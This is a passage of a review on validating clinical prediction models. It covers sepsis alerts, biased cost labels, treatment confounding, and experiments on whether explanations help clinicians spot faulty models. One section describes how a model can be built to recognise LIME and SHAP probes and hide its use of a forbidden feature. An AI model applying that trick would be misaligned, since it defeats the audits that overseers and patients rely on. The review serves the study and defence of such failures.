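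In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the original and updated versions of a proprietary sepsis model on 227,091 visits and stays at four US health systems. The new version's AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. When the researchers excluded predictions made after staff had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, the new version's AUC fell only slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. For patients it correctly flagged, the warning typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of these orders, depending on the health system. This is good evidence that the new version does more than repeat what staff already suspect.

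The model still raises many false alarms. At a threshold that catches 60% of patients with sepsis, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who would develop sepsis in the next 12 hours. The model also can't give a reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria during that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up 10% to 30% of sepsis cases.

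Two other studies tested the new version in silent trials, in which staff could not see its scores. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) used 198,494 visits and stays at Mass General Brigham, a health system in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 overall, but 68% of these patients had gone home from the emergency department, and very few of them had sepsis. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. The overall AUC partly reflects the model's ability to tell apart two groups with very different rates of disease, as with the X-rays that Zech and colleagues pooled from two hospitals.

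Dutta and colleagues conclude that accuracy did not fall significantly before treatment, but they also report a lower AUC of 0.75 for predictions made before the first lactate order. A measure of precision rose from 0.24 to 0.38 at the same cut-off, so excluding later predictions probably also changed which patients they were comparing. This makes the lower AUC hard to interpret.

The second silent trial, a preprint, shows how much a model's measured performance can depend on the method of evaluation. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) covered 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals. With one score per stay, the AUC was 0.86, and there were six false alerts for every true one. When the researchers instead judged predictions throughout the stay by whether sepsis followed within eight hours, the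 AUC was 0.62, and there were 24 false alerts for every true one. The second method is closer to what staff experience, since alerts reach them throughout a patient's stay.

Hospitals often silence repeat alerts to spare staff, but in this study, silencing alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUC to 0.53. An early false alarm could block a later warning that mattered. The hospitals had not retrained the model on their own records, which may partly explain why Wong and colleagues found a higher AUC, between 0.75 and 0.85, for individual predictions over 12 hours.

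Staff may stop responding to alerts when many of them are false. At one health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic model's alerts in 2023, according to the commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* (2026).

### A label that depends on doctors' orders

All three studies of the new version used a label called Sepsis-3. To receive it, a patient must have signs of organ failure, and staff must have ordered both a culture and antibiotics. If staff don't recognise a patient's sepsis, the studies count the patient as not having it and a model's correct alert as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

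An alert can also change a patient's care in a way that makes the alert count as correct. Suppose that a patient's kidneys are failing for some reason other than infection. The alert leads the doctor to order a culture and antibiotics as a precaution, and the record now meets the definition of sepsis. This could have inflated the results of Wong and colleagues, who tested the model after hospitals had started to use it. However, they found that sepsis rates had not changed, and the alerts had replaced those of an older model, which made a large shift in behaviour less likely. The silent trials are also reassuring, because their alerts could not have influenced anyone and their overall AUCs, 0.89 and 0.86, were within the range that Wong and colleagues reported.

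The labels may also date the onset of sepsis too late. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read summaries based on eight real cases. On average, they recommended starting antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. In the trial by Dutta and colleagues, the typical correct warning came 3.4 hours before that point. A warning can therefore come before the labelled onset but after the time when clinicians would recommend treatment. The survey doesn't show that real doctors would have acted before the warning, because sepsis is probably easier to recognise in a written summary than on a busy ward.

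The asthma rule has a more direct parallel in sepsis records. If doctors treat an infection before any organ fails, the patient never meets the definition of sepsis and is recorded as not having had it. A model trained on those records could learn that similar patients are safe, when prompt antibiotics protected them. Measuring accuracy only on predictions made before treatment, as Kamran and colleagues did, would not reveal this error, because these patients would still be labeled as free of sepsis.

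### Health costs in place of illness

The most serious labelling error was in a different kind of model, a commercial one that US health systems use to choose patients with complex needs for extra help. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a widely used model of this kind. It predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and health systems treated the prediction as a measure of how much help the patient needed.

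The researchers compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured illness, the two groups should have been about equally ill, but the Black patients were considerably sicker, with more signs of uncontrolled disease. Health systems spend less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients because of unequal access to care, so a model that predicts spending gives Black patients lower scores.

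In an invented example, two women have the same illnesses. One sees specialists regularly, and her care costs $12,000 a year. The other struggles to get appointments, and hers costs $7,000. Even with perfectly accurate predictions, a programme that accepts patients with predicted costs above $10,000 would take the first woman and turn away the second, who probably needs the help more.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that correcting the disparity would raise the percentage of Black patients receiving extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. This estimate covers only who would be selected and doesn't measure how much sicker anyone became for lack of help.

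Too little care made Black patients look healthier than they were. This error was easier to prove than the one in the asthma rule, where intensive treatment had made patients look safe, because the researchers could compare the score with separate evidence in the records of how ill each patient was.

### Deaths after hospitals introduced alerts

The review *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* (2025) covered 11 studies of sepsis alerts, only three of which measured patient outcomes or changes in care after hospitals introduced the alerts.

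The simplest way to test whether an alert saves lives is to compare death rates before and after a hospital switches it on. Dutta and colleagues describe one such study of the original Epic model, in which the odds of dying in hospital from sepsis fell by 44%. That is surprisingly good for a model that did so badly in Michigan, and they warn that it may be misleading. The study used billing codes to identify sepsis, and staff who think more about sepsis because of the alert may diagnose milder cases. Suppose a hospital used to record 100 cases a year, with 20 deaths. If it now also records 50 milder cases, with two deaths, the death rate falls from 20% to about 15%, even though the alert has prevented no deaths.

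TREWS (the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System), developed at Johns Hopkins, has some of the most favourable results. When it raises an alert, a clinician can review the patient and confirm or dismiss the suspicion of sepsis. A prospective study published in 2022 followed 6,877 patients with sepsis at five hospitals. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* (2026), a review, reports that mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours, a relative reduction of 18.7%. These figures imply death rates of roughly 14% with quick confirmation and 18% without it.

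The researchers adjusted for differences between the patients but did not randomly assign clinicians to respond quickly or slowly. A team that confirms an alert promptly may be less busy or more attentive, and might have given antibiotics just as quickly without TREWS. The invented figures below show how much this could distort the comparison. They assume that TREWS has no effect on any patient, that 14% of patients die under prompt teams and 18% under slow teams, and that prompt teams confirm 90% of alerts in time while slow teams confirm 10%.

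| | Deaths when the team confirmed within three hours | Deaths when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt teams | 126 of 900 | 14 of 100 |
| Slow teams | 18 of 100 | 162 of 900 |
| All teams | 144 of 1,000 (14.4%) | 176 of 1,000 (17.6%) |

A useless tool would appear to lower mortality by 3.2 percentage points. The real teams probably didn't divide so neatly, and the bias could also run the other way. If clinicians respond fastest to the patients who look sickest, TREWS will seem less helpful than it is unless the adjustment fully accounts for how sick those patients were. The study supports a link between prompt responses to alerts and better survival, but it can't show how much of the benefit comes from the alert.

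Assigning alerts at random removes this difficulty. Arabi and colleagues switched on an electronic sepsis alert in 45 wards at five hospitals, in random order. Critical Care Reviews notes that the alert ran silently on the wards still waiting for it. Among 60,055 patients, the risk of dying in hospital within 90 days was 15% lower where staff could see the alert, according to *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality*. So a sepsis alert can save lives, but Epic's model and TREWS may not have the same effect, because they calculate risk and alert staff differently.

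### Finding patients whom a model has harmed

None of these studies documents a patient who was denied acute care, or received it late, because a model mistook the effect of treatment for low risk. This is weak reassurance, because the studies were not designed to find such patients. Most compared scores with diagnoses, and the TREWS study compared deaths after quick and slow responses.

Sepsis alerts are also an unlikely place to find this kind of harm, since they are meant to prompt more care. They could cause it if staff took the absence of an alert as a sign that a patient was safe. Kamran and colleagues raise this concern about the original Epic model, which flagged only one in five patients with sepsis before staff acted. If clinicians followed the model, the other four might not be monitored or treated in time. The researchers did not test whether this happened.

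The cost model is closer to a documented case because it directed help away from people who needed it. But that help was extra support for patients with complex needs, not emergency treatment, and the model erred because those people had received too little care in the past.

Harm from treatment confounding would be hard to notice in ordinary records. If a hospital sends home a patient with asthma whose predicted risk of death is 1%, and the patient dies, the death looks like bad luck, because one in 100 such patients would be expected to die even if the model were right. The error would become visible only if someone counted deaths separately for patients with asthma and found far more than the model predicted. Even then, investigators could not attribute the deaths to the model without estimating how many of these patients would have died even if admitted.

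## Experiments on whether explanations expose wrong reasons

Staff could avoid such deaths if they noticed the error before acting on the prediction. Software might help by showing a doctor which features led to a low predicted risk, so that the doctor sees when one of them makes no sense. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the US Food and Drug Administration, which oversees medical software, has asked developers to make a model's logic as transparent as possible for this reason. This works only if the explanation describes the model correctly and the clinician spots the fault and changes the decision, and researchers have tested both conditions.

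### How attribution methods work

An attribution method is a post hoc explanation that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. The scores for an X-ray's pixels form a heat map, and the scores for the predictors in a patient's record usually form a ranked list.

The simplest heat map uses the gradient, which measures how sensitive the network's score for pneumonia is to a very slight change in each pixel's brightness. If *S*(*x*) is the score for image *x*, the map consists of the slopes ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ, one for each pixel *i*. If the score is a weighted sum of the pixel values, these slopes are the weights.

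A slope describes only the effect of a small change. If the score for pneumonia is already close to its maximum, slightly altering the diseased area may hardly affect it, and the map will show little there. A method called integrated gradients gets around this by starting from a baseline, such as a black image, brightening it in steps until it becomes the real one, and averaging the slopes along the way:

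attribution of pixel *i* = (*x*ᵢ − baselineᵢ) × average of ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ between the baseline and *x*

Grad-CAM uses the slopes at one of the network's last layers, where the image has shrunk to a small grid, so it colours a broad, smooth patch instead of scattered pixels.

LIME and SHAP are commonly used to explain predictions made from patient records. LIME makes many altered copies of one patient's record, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results. SHAP estimates each feature's Shapley value, a concept from game theory. This is the average change in the prediction when that feature is added, taken over every possible order of adding the patient's features one at a time.

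Suppose a model's average predicted risk of death is 10%. For one patient, it predicts 8% using only the patient's asthma, 18% using only their fast breathing, and 12% using both.

| Order in which features are added | Change due to asthma | Change due to fast breathing |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma first | −2 points (10% to 8%) | +4 points (8% to 12%) |
| Fast breathing first | −6 points (18% to 12%) | +8 points (10% to 18%) |
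| Average | −4 points | +6 points |

The two averages add up to +2 points, the difference between this patient's 12% and the overall 10%. A doctor would see that asthma lowered the predicted risk by 4 points and fast breathing raised it by 6.

### Heat maps from scrambled networks

An explanation of a network should change if someone destroys what the network has learned. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced trained networks' weights with random numbers, one layer after another, and compared the heat maps before and after. Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but two variants, Guided BackProp and Guided Grad-CAM, produced almost the same maps from the randomized networks. Guided BackProp calculates gradients but discards negative values on the way back through the network. Its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a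 program that outlines shapes in a picture without any training.

The integrated gradients picture hardly changed when the researchers randomised several blocks of layers. The outline of a bird was still visible, although the positive and negative scores no longer matched the originals. This is partly because the formula multiplies each slope by the pixel's difference from the baseline. With a black baseline, a black pixel scores zero whatever the network has learned, so the shape of the original image remains visible.

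The researchers also trained networks on shuffled labels. These networks could only memorise the labels, and they did no better than guessing on new images. Integrated gradients still produced a recognisable digit when applied to such a network, which an analyst could have mistaken for a legitimate explanation.

These tests may be too harsh on some methods. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the images. The researchers built pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and Guided BackProp both highlighted the object that mattered, and their maps differed from those of a random network. When a picture has only one object, a good map and a useless one may both outline it. Chest X-rays are probably closer to that case, since they all show the same ribs, heart and lungs. A map can therefore look anatomically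 sensible but reveal little about the network.

### Heat maps compared with radiologists' markings

Grad-CAM passed both of the 2018 tests, but a map can depend on the network and still point to the wrong place. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (2026), a preprint, compared Grad-CAM maps with the areas radiologists marked as abnormal. On 520 findings in X-rays from Stanford Hospital, the hottest point on the map fell inside the marked area for 57.5% of findings with one type of network and 38.1% with another. Radiologists who marked the single most representative point hit the area 88.8% of the time. On X-rays from two hospitals in Vietnam, the figures for the two networks were 32.7% and 22.4%.

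A miss may mean that the network used a shortcut, or that it used the right evidence and Grad-CAM put the patch in the wrong place. A map may also hit the marked area when the network hasn't used sound evidence. The better network's maps hit the marked area for 96.4% of enlarged hearts in one set of X-rays, but the heart is large and always in roughly the same position. A network that relied on chest drains might also score well, because a drain often runs through the area where the lung has collapsed.

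To find out whether heat maps reveal shortcuts, researchers need a network whose shortcut they already know.

### Planted shortcuts

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained networks on images in which they had planted shortcuts. Some of the networks estimated bone age from hand X-rays. The researchers pasted a hospital tag onto the training X-rays of children who had not reached puberty, so a network could identify this group from the tag alone. They also planted stripes and blurred backgrounds, and repeated the experiment with knee X-rays and photographs of dogs.

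Next they checked that the networks had learned the shortcut. They took untagged images that a network had assigned to other age groups, added the tag, and counted how often the network switched its answer to "before puberty". They treated a network as relying on the tag if it switched more than 85% of the time. The comparison networks switched less than 10% of the time.

When an X-ray carried the tag, the heat maps highlighted it, but they also tended to highlight it for networks that didn't use the tag. The table shows how closely the maps for bone age resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and two random images score close to 0.

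| Method | Network relies on the tag | Network ignores the tag |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| SmoothGrad (averages gradients over noisy copies) | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 |
| Guided BackProp | 0.81 | 0.61 |

A developer who saw the tag highlighted could easily conclude, wrongly, that a sound network was relying on it. All the methods did poorly at detecting reliance on the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

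An unknown shortcut is harder to find, because the developer may be examining X-rays that don't contain it. Adebayo and colleagues took untagged X-rays and compared the maps from networks that relied on the tag with those from networks that didn't. They concluded that the maps would not alert a developer, but their similarity scores are less clear-cut. Guided BackProp scored 0.75, so its maps from the two kinds of network were hard to tell apart. The other three methods scored between 0.35 and 0.39, which the researchers class as weak similarity. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown shortcuts. Differences between the maps could help a developer who trains a clean network for comparison, but they are little use to a doctor, who sees maps from only one network.

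Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a network with a planted shortcut, the median rating was 4 among people who saw no explanations and 3 among those who saw one of three kinds of explanation without a warning about shortcuts.

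Only one group gave the faulty network a median rating of 2. The researchers had warned this group about possible shortcuts and given them TCAV, which measures how strongly a network depends on a concept the user names in advance, such as "hospital tag". The researchers concluded that no method was effective for people who hadn't been warned. That seems slightly too strong, because with two of the three methods, people who hadn't been warned gave the sound network a 4 and the faulty one a 3. Still, a hospital might use a faulty network despite a rating of 3.

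### Hiding a feature on purpose

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2019) showed that a developer can deliberately hide a model's use of a forbidden feature from these two explanation methods, whereas the networks in the planted-shortcut experiments were not designed to deceive. LIME and SHAP both run the model on altered records, many of which combine values that no real patient would have together, such as the age of a child and the medical history of a 90-year-old. A developer can add a component that recognises these artificial records, so that the model uses the forbidden feature for real people and a harmless one for the artificial records. The explanation then lists the harmless feature. The paper demonstrated this on datasets including COMPAS, which contains records about criminal defendants. *SHLIME* (2025) has since proposed a defence.

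The asthma error did not arise this way, since the pneumonia researchers had nothing to hide. The attack matters more when a hospital buys a model with a secret formula and can inspect only the company's explanations. A similar problem could also arise by accident, because training does little to control a model's output for patients who don't exist. An explanation based on such patients may therefore describe behaviour that never affects a real one.

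Results like these strengthen Rudin's case for using interpretable models instead of explaining black boxes. In the additive pneumonia model, the asthma term that an expert reads is the same one that goes into the sum, so there is no separate explanation that could misdescribe the calculation. Her case is easier to make for a table of 46 variables than for an X-ray, because a single pixel means nothing by itself and nobody could read a sum of thousands of them. Even with a table, someone has to recognise that a term is wrong.

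### Clinicians given biased models

In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether clinicians would recognise a faulty model from its heat maps. Between April 2022 and January 2023, they gave an online survey to hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The 457 participants each completed at least one case.

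Each case gave the symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray of a patient in hospital with acute respiratory failure. The clinicians separately judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They saw two cases without AI and then six with a model's predictions. A standard model supplied the predictions for three of the six, and a deliberately biased one supplied the rest. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see heat maps alongside the predictions and 231 to see the predictions alone.

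One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to patients aged 80 or over. According to the University of Michigan article, the researchers had trained it to predict age, and its heat maps highlighted features such as low bone density. Another was biased towards diagnosing heart failure in overweight people, and its heat maps highlighted body fat, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Jabbour said in an interview published by The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faults to be obvious and expected clinicians to see that the model was using irrelevant areas and disregard its predictions.

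| What the clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from no AI, in percentage points (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with heat maps | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with heat maps | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The biased models reduced the clinicians' accuracy by about 11 percentage points without heat maps and about 9 with them. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the difference at 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so heat maps may have prevented more than half of the loss in accuracy or made it slightly worse. But even an improvement of 7.2 points would have left the clinicians less accurate than they were without AI.

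The study was a web survey whose participants had a median age of 34, younger than clinicians generally. They may not have known how to read a heat map. A patch of colour over a collarbone isn't labelled "age", so the clinician has to work out what the network found there. A list with "aged over 80" as the main reason for diagnosing pneumonia might have been easier to challenge.

The type of error also matters. The Hospitalist reports that most of the lost accuracy without heat maps came from lower specificity, meaning clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients didn't have. The asthma rule would do the opposite and make people in danger look safe. Clinicians might be better or worse at resisting false reassurance than false alarms, and this experiment can't show which.

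Jabbour advised focusing on careful validation to find biased models before hospitals use them. *To explain or not to explain?* sets out the broader view that a system that has proved accurate doesn't necessarily need to come with explanations. Clinicians often rely on information from a trustworthy source without knowing exactly how it was produced. The article also cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise. But the usual tests of accuracy reward a model for learning the effects of past treatment, so validation can replace explanation only if it includes tests that would catch such a model.

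### Experiments in which explanations helped

Some experiments have found a clearer benefit from explanations, but they don't always test whether people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Anything that persuades clinicians to follow correct advice will improve their accuracy, whether or not they understand the advice.

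An explanation can make clinicians more accurate overall while they catch fewer of the model's errors. Suppose a model is right in 90 of 100 cases, and clinicians are right if they follow its good advice or reject its bad advice. If they follow 80% of its advice, good and bad alike, they get 72 + 2 = 74 cases right. If an explanation persuades them to follow 90%, they get 81 + 1 = 82 right. Their accuracy rises by 8 percentage points, but they catch one of the model's ten errors instead of two.

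*Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which established the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The experiment didn't include explanations, but it gives an idea of how much influence from wrong advice an explanation would have to overcome.

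In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, a 2025 radiography study, participants saw both a heat map and the AI's yes-or-no decision. Their accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 points when it was wrong, with a 9.6-point fall among students. The heat maps didn't protect everyone from being misled by wrong AI decisions, though these figures don't separate the effect of the heat maps from that of the decisions.

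Another experiment separated the effect of an AI's prediction from the effect of its explanation. In a study of 35 neurosurgeons who read 25 brain scans, accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction and to 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The additional increase with the heat map was not significant. The experiment appears in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review of 51 studies. Only six of the 51 explicitly tested safety. Two of those had positive results, two had negative results, one found no effect and one had mixed results.

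### Written reasons from a language model

Written explanations have produced a larger benefit. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to four groups. Everyone diagnosed the same 20 patients from scans and short descriptions. One group worked without AI, while the others saw the output of GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, in one of three formats:

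- a diagnosis with little or no explanation
- a list of the five most likely diagnoses, each with a short justification
- a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

Radiologists who read the step-by-step arguments were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those who worked without AI, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a diagnosis with little or no explanation. The researchers conclude that explaining the reasoning helps doctors identify and correct the model's mistakes.

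Part of the improvement may have come from better advice. GPT-4 gave the right diagnosis for 80% of patients when it wrote out the steps and 75% when it gave a plain diagnosis. The step-by-step format still had an advantage in an analysis that adjusted for whether the advice was correct. But the advantage was not significant when the researchers included only patients for whom the advice was right in every format or wrong in every format. They point out that this restriction excluded patients for whom GPT-4's help made more difference.

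The researchers also recorded how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as GPT-4. For the list, the table counts only GPT-4's first choice.

| Format | Diagnosis and explanation both right | Diagnosis right, explanation wrong | Diagnosis and explanation both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 90.1% | 81.2% | 30.6% |
| List of five diagnoses | 87.7% | 75.0% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step argument | 90.8% | 94.0% | 30.4% |

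When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists followed its diagnosis about as often with a step-by-step argument as without one, so the argument didn't help them catch more errors. It helped more than a plain diagnosis when GPT-4 was right. Radiologists agreed with GPT-4 94.0% of the time even when its reasoning was wrong, which suggests that they weren't checking the steps closely. These rates are imprecise because GPT-4 made only four or five wrong diagnoses in each of these two formats, and not always for the same patients.

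The list of five diagnoses did worse than the step-by-step argument, even though both gave reasons. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list can look complete, so doctors stop considering other diagnoses.

### Unsafe doses in a simulated ward

Clinicians can be good at rejecting dangerous advice without using the explanation. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) put 38 intensive care doctors in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a patient chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each doctor saw six patients with sepsis and chose doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure. The doctor then saw a recommendation, supposedly from an AI system, and chose the doses again.

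For two of the six patients, the recommendation was an extreme overdose or underdose. The doctors said they would stop 83% of these unsafe recommendations if the system were about to carry them out automatically. The figure is 92% if it includes doctors who asked for a senior opinion. They said they would also stop 29% of the safe recommendations. When the nurse argued for an unsafe dose, doctors changed their minds only 5% of the time.

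The screen offered four kinds of explanation, including the five most important pieces of patient data and the AI's predicted change in the risk of death. Half of the doctors provided usable eye-tracking data. They looked at unsafe recommendations 37% more often than at safe ones, but they didn't look more at the explanations, the chart or the monitor. They had already chosen their own doses, so they could probably see that a recommendation was wrong by comparing it with their own.

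That method depends on the doctor knowing roughly what the answer should be. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their extreme doses may have made the errors easier to catch than real errors would be. A 1% risk of death for a patient with asthma wouldn't look extreme, especially if the patient seemed fairly well.

Doctors also can't be relied on to discover the error from their patients' outcomes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, published in 2026, physicians used an AI system that wrongly classified some patients as highly sensitive to a treatment. They then saw who recovered, and the classification made no difference to recovery rates. Most physicians still kept giving the treatment more often to the supposedly sensitive patients and judged it more effective for them. This happened even in a second experiment, where the treatment had no effect.

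### Inspecting a whole model before use

A clinician at the bedside sees an explanation for one patient, while a developer can inspect the whole model before any patient depends on it, compare its behaviour across groups, and run further tests on anything odd. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model by Deasy and colleagues that predicted deaths in intensive care from a large number of variables that nobody had selected in advance. Closer inspection revealed that a priest's visit was a strong predictor of imminent death. A developer can see that this signal comes from the staff or family, and that the model could go wrong if visiting patterns changed. A clinician at the bedside might find the same explanation reasonable, since everyone there already knows that the patient is dying.

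Inspecting the whole model also makes it easier to find errors that affect few patients. Suppose one pneumonia patient in 50 has a condition that the model gives the wrong sign. Someone who reads all 56 terms of the additive model will come across that term. A doctor who sees explanations for five pneumonia patients a week will meet such a patient about once every ten weeks, and the explanation may not list the condition near the top.

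Post hoc explanations can help with this work. During the COVID-19 pandemic, DeGrave and colleagues used heat maps and other methods to show that networks for reading chest X-rays relied on shortcuts. This is compatible with the experiments on planted shortcuts, in which heat maps were more useful for checking a suspected fault than for finding an unknown one. Researchers who suspect that a network uses a hospital tag can look at the heat map, then erase the tag and see whether the prediction changes.

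The developer still needs clinical knowledge, because an engineer might see nothing strange about a negative weight for asthma. Explanations therefore seem more useful when clinicians and developers read a whole model together than when each doctor has to find faults alone. The evidence for this comes mainly from cases in which it worked, such as the pneumonia project, because these experiments mostly tested people who read one explanation at a time.

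### What a correct attribution leaves out

If SHAP reported with perfect accuracy that asthma had lowered a patient's predicted risk by 4 percentage points, the doctor would know how the model had used the asthma entry but not why people with asthma had died less often in the training data. Intensive care, earlier arrival at hospital or milder pneumonia could each have produced the same death rates, and the attribution would be 4 points in every case.

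*To explain or not to explain?* warns that clinicians may assume an explanation shows a cause when it shows only a correlation. A doctor who made that mistake could conclude that asthma protects people with pneumonia. A more sceptical doctor would still need another source to learn that the correlation came from treatment.

In the hypothetical example of rationed intensive care, a correct attribution wouldn't make doctors suspicious, because they expect severe illness to raise the risk of death. An interpretable model has the same limitation, because its terms also describe only how the recorded features relate to the recorded deaths.

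## Validation methods and the faults each one catches

Developers need evidence from outside the model to learn what would happen to patients without treatment, because the model's calculation doesn't show it. They can study how the hospital collected its records, find patients who received different care, or run a trial. Other common methods, such as testing the model on new patients, catch other faults.

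The asthma model is a good test case for all of these methods. In the invented version used earlier, a hospital sends its 1,000 pneumonia patients with asthma to intensive care, where 6% die. The model predicts a 6% risk of death, but 25% would die if they were sent home. A method catches the error if it gives the developers a reason to distrust the 6% prediction before the hospital sends anyone home.

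### Mapping patients and their treatment

Before training a model, developers can chart how patients entered the data. They start with everyone the model is for (here, adults who come to hospital with pneumonia) and count how many went home, to an ordinary ward, to intensive care or to another hospital, both overall and for each group of patients. In the invented hospital, the asthma row would show 0 at home, 0 on an ordinary ward and 1,000 in intensive care. A zero means the records contain no direct evidence about that group under that kind of care.

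For the real pneumonia data, the column for patients treated at home would have been empty, because Cooper and colleagues included only adults admitted to hospital from their own home or a nursing home. They excluded people with HIV, people who had been in hospital in the previous week and people transferred from another acute hospital. The variables did not include intensive care, so a chart of them would not have shown that patients with asthma received different care from the rest.

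Charting also helps find wrong labels. The researchers counted patients as alive if they went home, moved to another hospital or were still in hospital after 60 days. Someone who deteriorated, moved to a larger hospital and died there would count as a survivor.

This method needs records of treatment, including treatment that began after the prediction, but it doesn't need a model. *Treatment use in prognostic model research*, a 2017 review of studies of cardiovascular disease, found that researchers often reported too little about treatment for others to judge its effect on the results. It recommends recording treatment at the start of a study and during follow-up. Even a complete chart shows only where treatment could have distorted the outcomes, not by how much.

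### Reading the terms and changing an input

Reading every term of a model requires an interpretable model and clinicians who know how hospitals treat the disease. The method caught the asthma error because the term had the wrong sign, but it can easily miss the effect of a treatment that only halves a risk. Developers could improve their chances of catching such effects by asking clinicians to write down the direction and rough size they expect for each term before they see the graphs. A clinician who expected a disease to double the risk might then question a graph showing that it raised the risk by only a tenth.

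How the software fits the model also affects what clinicians see. Lengerich and colleagues used InterpretML, an open-source package that trains the terms in rotation, a little at a time. This spreads a shared effect across related variables so that one term doesn't absorb and hide it, but each graph may then show only part of the effect.

Developers can test a black-box model by changing one input and seeing how the output changes. To test the pneumonia network this way, the researchers would have had to switch the asthma entry from "no" to "yes" and also raise the number of diseases by one, since that variable seems to include asthma. Otherwise they would have created patients with asthma and no diseases, and a network's output for impossible patients is weak evidence of its output for real ones.

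Changing an input feature and checking whether the output changes is probably the most direct test for a shortcut. If adding a hospital tag to an X-ray changes the diagnosis, the network uses the tag. But the developers have to suspect the tag first. With 46 variables they can test every one, but an image has too many possible features for that.

For treatment confounding, the test shows that asthma lowers the predicted risk, but someone still has to recognize that this is surprising and work out why.

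### Subgroups and random test sets

In subgroup testing, developers calculate the AUC and calibration separately for different kinds of patients. This method works well when the model is wrong about the recorded outcomes of one group, as with the network that missed collapsed lungs in patients without chest drains. The asthma model passes, however, because it predicts 60 deaths among the 1,000 patients with asthma, and 60 die.

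Developers can still find clues about treatment by comparing the shapes of risk curves between subgroups. In the pneumonia data, Lengerich and colleagues found that the change in risk at a blood urea nitrogen level of 40 mg/dL was stronger for men, while women's risk rose continuously between 30 and 50. They suggest that doctors followed a treatment threshold more strictly for men.

A comparison can catch wrong labels only if it includes a second measure of what the labels are supposed to represent. For the model that predicted costs, that measure was separate evidence of how ill the patients were.

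A random test set is the weakest check on treatment confounding. Cooper and colleagues randomly set aside 30% of their patients, then repeated the split ten more times for the neural network. Among the 30% of patients with the lowest predicted risk, an average of 0.9% died, with a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across the 11 splits, so the first result was not just a lucky split. But every split drew on the same 78 hospitals, so any pattern their care created would appear in both the training and test patients.

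Collecting more records of the same kind wouldn't have helped either. In a separate experiment, the network's error rate hardly fell once it had trained on data from about 3,000 patients.

### External validation

External validation has the same weakness if the new hospital treats patients in the same way. The table shows five tests of the invented asthma model. The fourth row assumes a hospital that decides which patients to send home without regard to how ill they are.

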